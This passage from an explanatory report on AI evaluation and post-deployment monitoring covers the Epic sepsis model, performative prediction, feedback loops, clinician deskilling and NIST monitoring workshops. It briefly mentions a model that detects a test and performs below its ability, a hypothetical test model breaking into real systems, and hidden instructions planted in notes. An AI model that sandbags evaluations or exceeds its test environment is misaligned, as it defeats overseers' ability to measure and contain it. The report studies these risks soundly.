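- **Systemic impact** covers effects on institutions, the economy, society and the natural environment. For the triage tool, this could include waiting times at other hospitals that share a scanner.

The framework uses misinformation as an example. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements, but evaluators have to study users to find out whether those statements mislead anyone, because that depends on who is using the model and whether the application labels its output as synthetic. Any damage to public knowledge depends on factors such as fact-checking institutions and what people expect of the media.

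The layers do not have to come in order, and they do not divide neatly into work before and after release. For example, a vendor could watch nurses use the tool on a simulated shift before selling it. Systemic effects are harder to study in advance because some appear only when many people use a system, though forecasts and experience with similar technologies can give early indications.

The DeepMind team also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and three quarters tested text output. Only four tested audio and none tested video. Even the better-covered subjects had large gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 60 covered only text, and the team found little on age, religion, disability or social class. The collection was not exhaustive, but it gives a fair idea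 of what developers and researchers were neglecting.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues followed up the framework with *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, which reviews the methods and tools available for evaluating known risks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) uses the framework's layers to discuss disagreement among the people who label data for AI models. This disagreement concerns more than one layer because labelers' opinions help to shape what a model can do.

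Other work makes similar distinctions without adopting the three layers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues separate outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, from outcomes, which are the effects on people and institutions over time. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to examine systems after release. Their categories come from a NIST report on monitoring and include human interaction and large-scale impact. They say auditors still lack good benchmarks for how people and AI interact, so at least part of the gap that the DeepMind team found in 2023 remains.

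### How often do evaluations go beyond technical performance?

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, a review by Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), reports that 83 percent of evaluations of AI agents focus on technical correctness, while only 5 percent assess behaviour over time. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues (2026) repeat these figures but do not independently confirm them, since all five people who wrote the review also worked on the 2026 study.

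The reviewers screened 138 papers published between January 2023 and April 2025 and kept 84. They recorded which of four types of metric each paper included. Technical metrics appeared in 83 percent of the papers, safety and governance metrics in 53 percent, and human-centred and economic metrics in 30 percent each. Only 15 percent had both technical and human-centred metrics.

The technical category also includes speed and computing resource use, so the later description, "technical correctness", is too narrow. "Focus on" is too strong, because a paper that reported a single accuracy measurement and a year-long study of nurses' trust would still have counted towards the 83 percent.

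The 5 percent is about four papers. The published coding scheme has no category for behaviour over time, so readers cannot tell what qualified.

Some of the other figures are inconsistent. The review reports technical metrics in 96 percent of academic papers and 87 percent of industry papers, but 83 percent overall. An overall share must lie between the shares of the two groups, so either one of the figures is wrong or the percentages use different denominators. The human-centred figures have the same problem, with 34 and 57 percent in the two groups but 30 percent overall.

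The general direction is still believable because it agrees with the DeepMind survey and with the review by Mehrotra's team, in which most papers on trustworthiness included no explicit validation. But search terms such as "benchmark" and "metric" probably favoured technical papers, and companies keep some evaluations private. The exact percentages should therefore be given little weight, especially for agents released after April 2025.

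Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also describe failures in use, such as an AI system for taking drive-through orders that McDonald's shut down after repeated misunderstandings. In one case, it added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. The review gives no pre-release score for the system, so this example doesn't show whether testing had overstated how well it would work.

As a remedy, the reviewers propose scoring systems from 0 to 1 on four axes: technical (T), human-centred (H), temporal (R) and contextual (C). They suggest these weights for high-stakes uses:

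U = 0.30T + 0.25H + 0.20R + 0.25C

In the paper's example, a system that scores 0.9 on T (technical) but 0.2 on both H and R gets 0.55 overall, which implies a C (contextual) score of 0.76. The combined score is an improvement on T alone, but adding the scores lets high scores on some axes offset low scores on others. A system with perfect T and C scores and 0.2 on H and R would get 0.64, more than a system with 0.6 on every axis. A hospital could avoid this by setting a minimum score for each axis.

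### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for medical records, released a model to predict sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

Researchers often judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

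Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. When University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's patients from 2018 and 2019, they got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert in 6,971 of 38,455 hospitalisations, and 843 of those alerted hospitalisations involved sepsis. It raised no alert for another 1,709 patients with sepsis, two thirds of all those who had it.

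Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the start of sepsis to a clinician's response, such as ordering antibiotics. In effect, its model predicted when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong by its own definition, but he thought the definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

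Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model to the hospital, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A low threshold could explain some of the false alarms but not the low AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed at least as many cases. The tuning objection is stronger, because the model's performance varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital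 factors*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. This version is trained on local data and uses a clinical consensus definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

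| Version | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in the first Michigan study; 0.65–0.84 in the 2026 comparison |
| 2 (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 in the 2026 comparison |

This time the developer's figures held up fairly well, and the new version beat the old one at every site. A developer's own test can therefore be a reasonable guide, at least when it uses a definition that matters to the people relying on it. But a hospital could not use the published range to decide what score should trigger an alert. To catch 60 percent of cases, the University of Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would have needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would probably have caught far fewer cases.

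False alarms remained common. At Michigan's threshold, the model would catch about 25 of the 41 sepsis cases in every 1,000 encounters and wrongly flag about 163 other patients. These figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on such early scores. This excluded 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

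Wong and colleagues studied a model that clinicians were already using, so its alerts may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, and the model could therefore have helped produce the diagnoses that made it look accurate. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study was not designed to find out whether fewer patients died.

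### Is safety a property of a model?

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 AI as Normal Technology essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that researchers are testing the wrong thing, because most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies a setting. Their main concern is misuse. A phishing email may look like any other work email, and the harm lies in the web page or attachment it leads to. A model that receives only a request for the email has no information to distinguish the two, so the only way to make it refuse phishing is to make it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve defences elsewhere, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

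Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are unacceptable however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. The essay at first also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but they withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether someone has consented. They still thought it worthwhile for many developers to block all nudes, because society loses much less from that than from blocking all emails. So even when a model lacks context, the case for building a safeguard into it can depend on how much society loses as a result.

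In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues more broadly that no model is safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he distinguishes safety from reliability, which testers can measure in a single component. A component can be reliable but dangerous, as when a government uses accurate facial recognition to persecute a minority, or unreliable but safe enough, as when pilots use imperfect weather forecasts but also have live measurements and training for sudden changes. For safety-critical work, Dobbe often prefers simpler models built for the purpose.

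*ai safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that many safeguards belong outside the model but argues against making this a blanket rule. It argues that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that they need judgement to decide which.

Testing the model itself is useful partly because some abilities stay with it in every setting. A model that can plan and carry out a complex cyberattack can do so whether a hospital or a criminal is running it. The setting determines whether anyone uses the ability and whether defences stop them, but it helps to know about the ability beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor agree on this point. They want red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

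Testing in advance also matters more when people cannot undo the harm. A hospital that discovers a run of missed strokes can withdraw the triage tool and protect later patients, though not those it has already failed. After the release of an engineered pathogen, there may be no comparable chance to learn and repair. Narayanan and Kapoor played down this risk in 2024, arguing that the information was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. That argument weakens as models get better at helping with laboratory work, and finding out whether they have improved requires testing them.

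Releasing a model's weights (its parameters) removes another chance to correct mistakes. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot recall the copies or control how they are used, and some people may remove the safeguards. A useful test of such a model therefore has to measure what it can do without safeguards.

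These arguments justify testing models before release, but they do not show that safety is a property of the model. A successful attack in a test shows that the model has a dangerous ability, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because someone may later find better instructions or connect the model to better tools, and a model that detects the test may perform below its ability. Even a model with no dangerous abilities of this kind could make a hospital less safe if nurses relied on its wrong answers.

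Who does the testing also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer has little reason to look hard for misuse it cannot prevent, because if it found any, it would have to admit that it released the model knowing about the risk. They want outsiders to lead the search, but add that outsiders' funding deserves scrutiny too.

### When a test reaches real systems

A test meant to reveal a model's dangers before anyone is exposed to them can itself cause harm. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model can break into computer systems by having it attack a simulated company, but someone misconfigures the network and leaves the model connected to the internet. The testers have told the model that everything it encounters is simulated, so it may break into a real company's systems while following their instructions.

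Testing a model is also a way of using it. A test involves operators, instructions and a network, and a mistake can harm people, including outsiders who never agreed to take part. Before starting, testers therefore need to know what the model can reach, who is watching it and how to stop it, as a hospital would before installing the triage tool. Cutting off all outside connections reduces the danger but makes the test less like real use, so a laboratory studying how a model behaves on the open internet has to decide how much of the internet to imitate and how much risk to accept.

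## How use changes the conditions a system was built for

A vendor tests a triage model on records it had no part in producing. Once a hospital installs the model, its scores affect which patients doctors see first, what nurses type and what goes into next year's records. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the conditions it works in or the data it later receives. Other changes, such as the closure of a nearby clinic, would have happened without the model, and an update may be enough to deal with them. Feedback loops are harder to handle because people may also react to the update.

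### Three kinds of feedback

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes control, behaviour and exogenous feedback. The framework comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score for the result and adjusts its behaviour. The paper applies it to any AI system that people use and update, including chatbots, and proposes a document for recording the effects over time. A hypothetical chatbot that helps people write job application letters can serve as an example.

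In control feedback, the current situation affects the program's next action. For example, if an applicant complains that a draft is too long, the next draft is shorter. A model can react to its users in this way even when its parameters are fixed, because the conversation it is continuing now includes the complaint.

In behaviour feedback, data about past use changes the rule that the program follows. The vendor collects thumbs-up ratings from users and trains the next version to earn more of them. If applicants like letters that exaggerate their achievements, later versions will exaggerate more. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, had this kind of loop. Users could flag replies as biased, inappropriate or lacking context, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later updates.

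Exogenous feedback occurs when the world around the system changes in response to it. Suppose employers receive so many fluent cover letters written with a chatbot's help that they stop treating fluency as a sign of a good candidate and start giving applicants a timed test. The chatbot's advice is now less useful, although nobody has changed the model and the vendor may have no data about what employers do. Gilbert and colleagues think chatbots are especially prone to exogenous feedback, and point to chatbots' effects on web search, content recommendation and many kinds of writing. A chatbot can also influence someone long after a conversation ends, so examining its replies one at a time will miss part of its effect.

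In principle, a developer could turn exogenous feedback into one of the other kinds by having the program predict and allow for employers' reactions. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this is possible in practice, because the program would need very rich observations and have to plan very far ahead. *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (van de Poel, 2023) gives another reason for doubt. Some consequences are hard to foresee because designers lack knowledge, and more research before release would help with those. But others depend on choices that people have yet to make, so research could not settle them in advance.

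### Shifts in the data and their causes

Statisticians describe such changes by what happens to the data. Let x be what a model receives, such as a letter, and y the outcome it predicts, such as an interview. P(x) is how often each kind of letter turns up, and P(y|x) is the chance of an interview given a letter of that kind. A change in P(x) is covariate shift, and a change in P(y|x) is concept drift. (Some writers use "concept drift" more loosely, for any change in the data over time.)

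The table follows 1,000 applications, with invented numbers. At first, 200 letters are polished and 800 are plain. The chatbot then reverses the proportions.

| | Before the chatbot | After, if employers do not react | After, if employers still hold 140 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished letters | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Plain letters | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of an interview with a polished letter | 30% | 30% | 15% |
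| Chance of an interview with a plain letter | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Interviews | 140 | 260 | 140 |

The middle column shows only covariate shift. A model that predicts interviews from letters could still be accurate for each kind of letter, though it might be less so for polished ones if its training data included few of them. But employers have time for only 140 interviews, so they become choosier about polished letters. The last column also shows this concept drift, and a model that still gives polished letters a 30 percent chance of an interview overestimates their chances by a factor of two.

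Exogenous feedback includes the cause of a shift as well as the shift itself, whichever of the two kinds it is. The figures in the last column would be the same if schools had started teaching everyone to write polished letters. In that case, the vendor could retrain the model on new applications and expect the correction to last for a while. But if the chatbot caused the change, and a new version recommends something else, such as a personal anecdote, applicants will soon be sending employers letters full of anecdotes. The data alone may not show which happened, so someone has to find out how applicants and employers are using the system.

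### How models age

Models can go out of date without any feedback. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured how prediction errors change as a model ages. They tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and the weather in Basel. In each of many simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. They divided the later error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 meant the mean squared error had doubled.

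Performance deteriorated in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Sometimes the error grew slowly, and sometimes it jumped after a long period of good results. In other cases, the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened, so an average would have hidden the problem. The choice of model also mattered, since on one dataset a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions while a simpler linear model stayed accurate.

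Vela and colleagues deliberately chose datasets in which the outcome showed no abrupt changes. They concluded that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. That conclusion goes too far. A fixed model gives the same prediction for the same input, so apart from chance, its average error can rise only if the inputs or their relation to the outcome have changed. Either can change without an abrupt change in the outcome. The results do support the more practical point that people cannot tell when a model will fail just by watching the quantity it predicts.

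Ageing is not evidence of a feedback loop, since models trained on weather data also aged, and no forecast changes the next day's temperature in Basel. The 91 percent figure should not be applied to today's language models and agents, because Vela and colleagues studied models that predict a single number from a year of records, and training on only one year may itself have made them age faster. A chatbot can also go out of date in other ways, for instance when users learn which phrases get the answer they want.

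Later work on medicine found a similar pattern. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan and Bates, 2025) describes a study of five models that predicted the risks of heart surgery, using British data from 2012 to 2019. The study found strong evidence that the models' performance declined over time. The researchers attributed this to changes in the patients' data and in how much each variable mattered. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 paper on clinical AI, points out that working procedures, record-keeping and software also keep changing once a model is part of routine care.

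Google Flu Trends, a well-known early example, used people's searches to estimate how many had flu. The estimates were very successful at first. According to *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018), nobody updated the model as people's search habits shifted, and in later years it overestimated flu. This was concept drift, because the same searches had come to indicate less flu. It was not necessarily feedback, since people can change what they search for without seeing Google's estimates.

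### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative if they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. The paper works out mathematically what happens when a developer keeps retraining the model that makes such predictions.

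The usual theory of machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model people use. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution of cases that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the model's loss on a case Z, meaning the penalty for its error on that case. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it helps to produce:

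PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θ)

Retraining does not minimise this quantity directly. The developer collects data while the current model, θₜ, is in use, and then chooses the parameters that fit those data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z from D(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. It is then already the best fit to that data, and there is no reason to retrain it as long as people keep responding in the same way.

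Suppose that police in one district send out patrols according to a forecast of weekly incidents. Without the forecast they would record 10 incidents a week. Patrols follow the forecast, and officers on patrol notice and record things that nobody would otherwise have reported, so each forecast incident adds half a recorded one:

recorded incidents = 10 + ½ × forecast

The police start with a forecast of 0 and retrain the model regularly, so that each new forecast equals the last recorded figure.

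| Forecast | Recorded incidents | Error | Share of records produced by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 43% |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 47% |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 50% |

The forecasts approach 20, where the error is zero and half of the records exist only because of the forecast. Anyone who watched only the error would see steady improvement, even as the data became less informative about what would happen without the forecast.

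The extra incidents may be real, so the records may be accurate. But the forecast can mislead people who use it to compare places. In a second district with the same underlying rate, where the commander ignored the forecast, it would settle at 10, also with no error. Someone comparing the two forecasts could conclude that one district has twice as much crime as the other. The forecasts would be a sound basis for deciding how many clerks each station needs to process reports, but not for deciding which district is more dangerous. Accuracy inside a loop does not establish that a system is trustworthy, because people may rely on the system for something the accuracy figure does not measure.

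Patrols can also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues note. If each forecast incident prevented half an incident instead of adding half to the records, repeated retraining would bring the forecast to about 6.7, again with no error. If a commander then withdrew the patrols because the number was low and reliable, it would return to 10.

#### When retraining settles down

In the patrol example, retraining converges because the data react only moderately to the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition:

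ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, the distances shrink and retraining approaches a single stable point.

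For the patrols, ε is ½. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the limit is 1 and ε is below it. The forecast's distance from 20 halves each time, as the table shows. If each forecast incident added a whole recorded incident, ε would be 1, and the forecasts would keep rising without end, from 0 to 10, 20, 30 and beyond.

Dividing a fixed number of patrols between two districts according only to the crimes police discover can also end with every patrol in one district. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2018 model by Danielle Ensign and others in which this eventually happens even if that district's crime rate is only slightly higher.

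#### Stable does not mean best

A stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to lending. Suppose that half of a bank's applicants start with a 60 percent chance of default and half with 40 percent. The bank's forecast then moves the true chance by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50 percent. The stable forecasts are 62.5 and 37.5 percent, and both come true. But the bank would get a slightly lower average squared error by forecasting 66.7 and 33.3 percent. The true rates would then be 63.3 and 36.7 percent, so the forecasts would be exaggerated, but they would make applicants easier to predict by moving the true rates further from 50 percent.

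Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together when the data react weakly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in other cases a stable model can be far from optimal, and they develop methods that minimise the performative risk directly. These methods would not help the police, because a forecast of 20 already has a performative risk of zero, the lowest possible. They might not help the bank's applicants either, because the optimum is best only for someone who wants a low prediction error. To protect the applicants, the bank would have to include the harm from defaults in the loss, or judge the model by something else.

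The theory also covers people who adapt to get a better result, such as the nurses who type "collapsed" to get patients seen sooner. But it assumes that D(θ) does not change over time, so that installing the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fails when people form habits. If the hospital went back to last year's version of the triage tool, the nurses would probably go on typing "collapsed", so the data would differ from last year's.

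The convergence condition is also hard to check for large models. The loss of a neural network usually has many dips and ridges across its parameters, which violates the curvature requirement. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, and studies when retraining reaches a stable point under that assumption. Perdomo and colleagues tested their own results in a credit scoring simulation that started with real data but used a formula to determine how applicants reacted.

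### Clinical models that spoil their own data

Hospitals use models to predict bad outcomes and prevent them, so a prediction can look wrong because the treatment worked. In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued that the better a model and the treatment based on it work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate.

Suppose 100 patients arrive with similar signs, and 40 of them would get worse if they had to wait. The triage tool correctly puts the risk at 40 percent and gives them all a priority of 2. Doctors see them within ten minutes and keep 30 of the 40 from getting worse. The records then show that only 10 of the 100 got worse, so the tool's estimate looks four times too high. If the vendor retrains the tool on those records, it will put the risk at 10 percent and give similar patients a priority of 4, so they will have to wait and 40 in every 100 will get worse.

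After another round of retraining, the patients move back up the queue. Perdomo and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a high forecast always prevents the outcome and a low forecast always allows it, so retraining alternates between high and low forecasts forever. Developers can avoid this cycle by recording which treatment each patient received and including it in the model. The tool can then estimate what would happen without early treatment, provided the records still include enough similar patients who did not get it.

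#### Forecasts that make themselves true

In the opposite kind of loop, staff withhold treatment from a patient because of a forecast. The 2025 paper *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model puts the chance of survival at 9 percent. The hospital requires a chance of at least 10 percent before it offers a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, so this patient does not get it and dies. The death goes into the training data, and the next version of the model predicts even lower survival for transplant patients.

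Adam and colleagues simulated this process with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at one hospital, roughly a tenth of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor believed it, the simulation changed the record from survival to death, as if the doctor had switched the patient from treatment to palliative care. The model then learned from the altered records. Wrong predictions of survival did not change the records, because the researchers assumed that those patients would have died with or without treatment.

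When doctors always believed the model, its false-positive rate kept rising with successive updates. A false positive here is a patient who would have survived but whom the model expects to die. In a test with a simple statistical model that started with a false-positive rate of 20 percent, the AUROC barely changed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would therefore have missed the problem. The false-positive rate still rose because the simulation reset the cut-off for predicting death after each update, partly using the altered records, and the model wrongly predicted death for more and more survivors.

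The simulated loop grew more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors whose trust fell as the model's false-positive rate rose, but such scepticism helps only if people can see the errors that matter. It helped with one type of model but not another, because the doctors judged the model by its errors on the original training data, where the second type seemed to be improving.

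In one comparison, a model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did worse than a model updated every year on clean data, but better than one updated on records that the feedback loop had altered. Updating a model is the usual way to keep it from becoming outdated, but it can do harm when feedback is present. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis because they assumed that whenever a doctor wrongly gave up on a patient who would have survived, the patient died. The study shows how the damage could build up, but it cannot measure how much occurs in real hospitals.

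#### Good predictions and worse care

A model can harm patients even if nobody retrains it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

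These invented figures, for 100 patients of each kind, show what happens to the model's apparent quality:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 70 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 30 | 70 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC goes up, because the treatment policy based on it has widened the survival gap it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen with a substantial class of models, including ones that were accurate before the hospital adopted them. Their proofs cover a simplified case in which the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one.

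They also looked at calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted percentages match what happens, so that 30 percent of the patients given a 30 percent chance of survival do survive. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for decisions, because the outcomes have not changed. The patrol forecast of 20 incidents is calibrated only after it is put to use, since the police would have recorded 10 without it.

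Neither rising nor falling accuracy shows by itself whether a clinical model is helping. The triage tool in the earlier example looked less accurate because doctors were preventing harm, while the cancer model looked more accurate because they were causing it. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors conclude that hospitals should judge such models by their effects on treatment and on patients' health. This is harder than measuring accuracy because the hospital has to estimate what would have happened to the same patients without the model.

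### Changes in the people who use the system

Doctors who doubt a model can slow a harmful loop, but only if they can still do the work themselves. A study of colonoscopy suggested that doctors might lose some of this ability. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points while it was in use.

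Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked what happens when the same doctors work without AI. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and, as part of a trial, used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while staff were getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

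The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The cause is much less certain, because the study was observational and compared two periods. Patients in the second period were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. More of them were also men, who have more adenomas than women. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but the adjustment may have missed other differences. The reason for the examination was also unknown in 37 percent of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that season or a longer-term trend could have contributed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used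 AI, which would have helped to rule out these explanations.

The study also does not show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found about the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and they found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference. The researchers also could not tell whether doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention on days without AI.

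A newer study found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
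|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the tool was statistically significant. Their detection rate looks higher in the last phase than in the first partly because the doctors who found fewer polyps did few of the later examinations. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the rates in the two phases were almost the same, with no clear sign that the group had lost skill or learned from the AI.

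The Norwegian study makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, but both results can be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians worked without it for a whole phase and may have had time to readjust. The studies also used different AI tools and counted different things, and a doctor who overlooked only very small adenomas would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. With so few experienced doctors, Pedersen and colleagues could not rule out a fall of around five percentage points in that group. Among the inexperienced doctors, about 17 months passed on average between the first and last phases, so improvement from ordinary practice may have hidden some loss. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the group's result depends mainly on the other four.

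## Detecting change in a system that is in use

The Polish researchers could look back over months of colonoscopies to find out whether doctors had changed. A hospital that relies on an AI tool needs to notice such changes as they happen. It can do this through monitoring, which means measuring a deployed system and its effects while people use it. Engineers have long monitored ordinary software by checking, for example, whether a server responds and how quickly. The triage tool could pass all such checks and still give patients the wrong scores.

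### What practitioners find hard

In April and May 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI after release. One had 33 participants from US federal agencies, another had 26 outside specialists, and the third had 157 outside experts from NIST's AI Consortium. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) combines the participants' comments with excerpts from 87 papers and sorts them into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table applies each category to the triage tool.

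| Category | Question | Something a hospital could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of patients with a wrong score |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Minutes a week when the tool is unavailable |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often nurses overrule wrong scores |
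| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Notes that contain hidden instructions to the model |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Missing entries in records the hospital must keep |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Waiting times at other hospitals nearby |

Participants' most general complaint was that monitoring has no trusted standards. They often did not know what to measure, which commercial tools worked, or what to do about an anomaly. They also described poor information sharing. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and a customer may know little about the model's parts or training data. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts, which their employers cannot see. Cost and a shortage of qualified staff were also obstacles.

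Rao and colleagues also saw a sign that researchers have neglected human factors. The subject took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and it had the longest list of problems, though only by six items to five for functionality. But five of the six are gaps, meaning subjects that get too little attention, compared with two of the five for functionality. This evidence is suggestive at best, because NIST chose whom to invite to the smaller workshops and gathered some of the papers from participants. The search for papers also ended in June 2025.

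Human factors are hard to monitor partly because the numbers that are easiest to collect are ambiguous. Suppose nurses overruled 12 percent of the triage tool's scores last year and 4 percent this year. The tool may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking it. To find out which, the hospital could look only at scores that a panel of doctors later judged wrong. If nurses used to correct 60 percent of those scores and now correct 20 percent, they are probably checking less.

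### From a measurement to a response

A monitoring process can be broken into seven steps:

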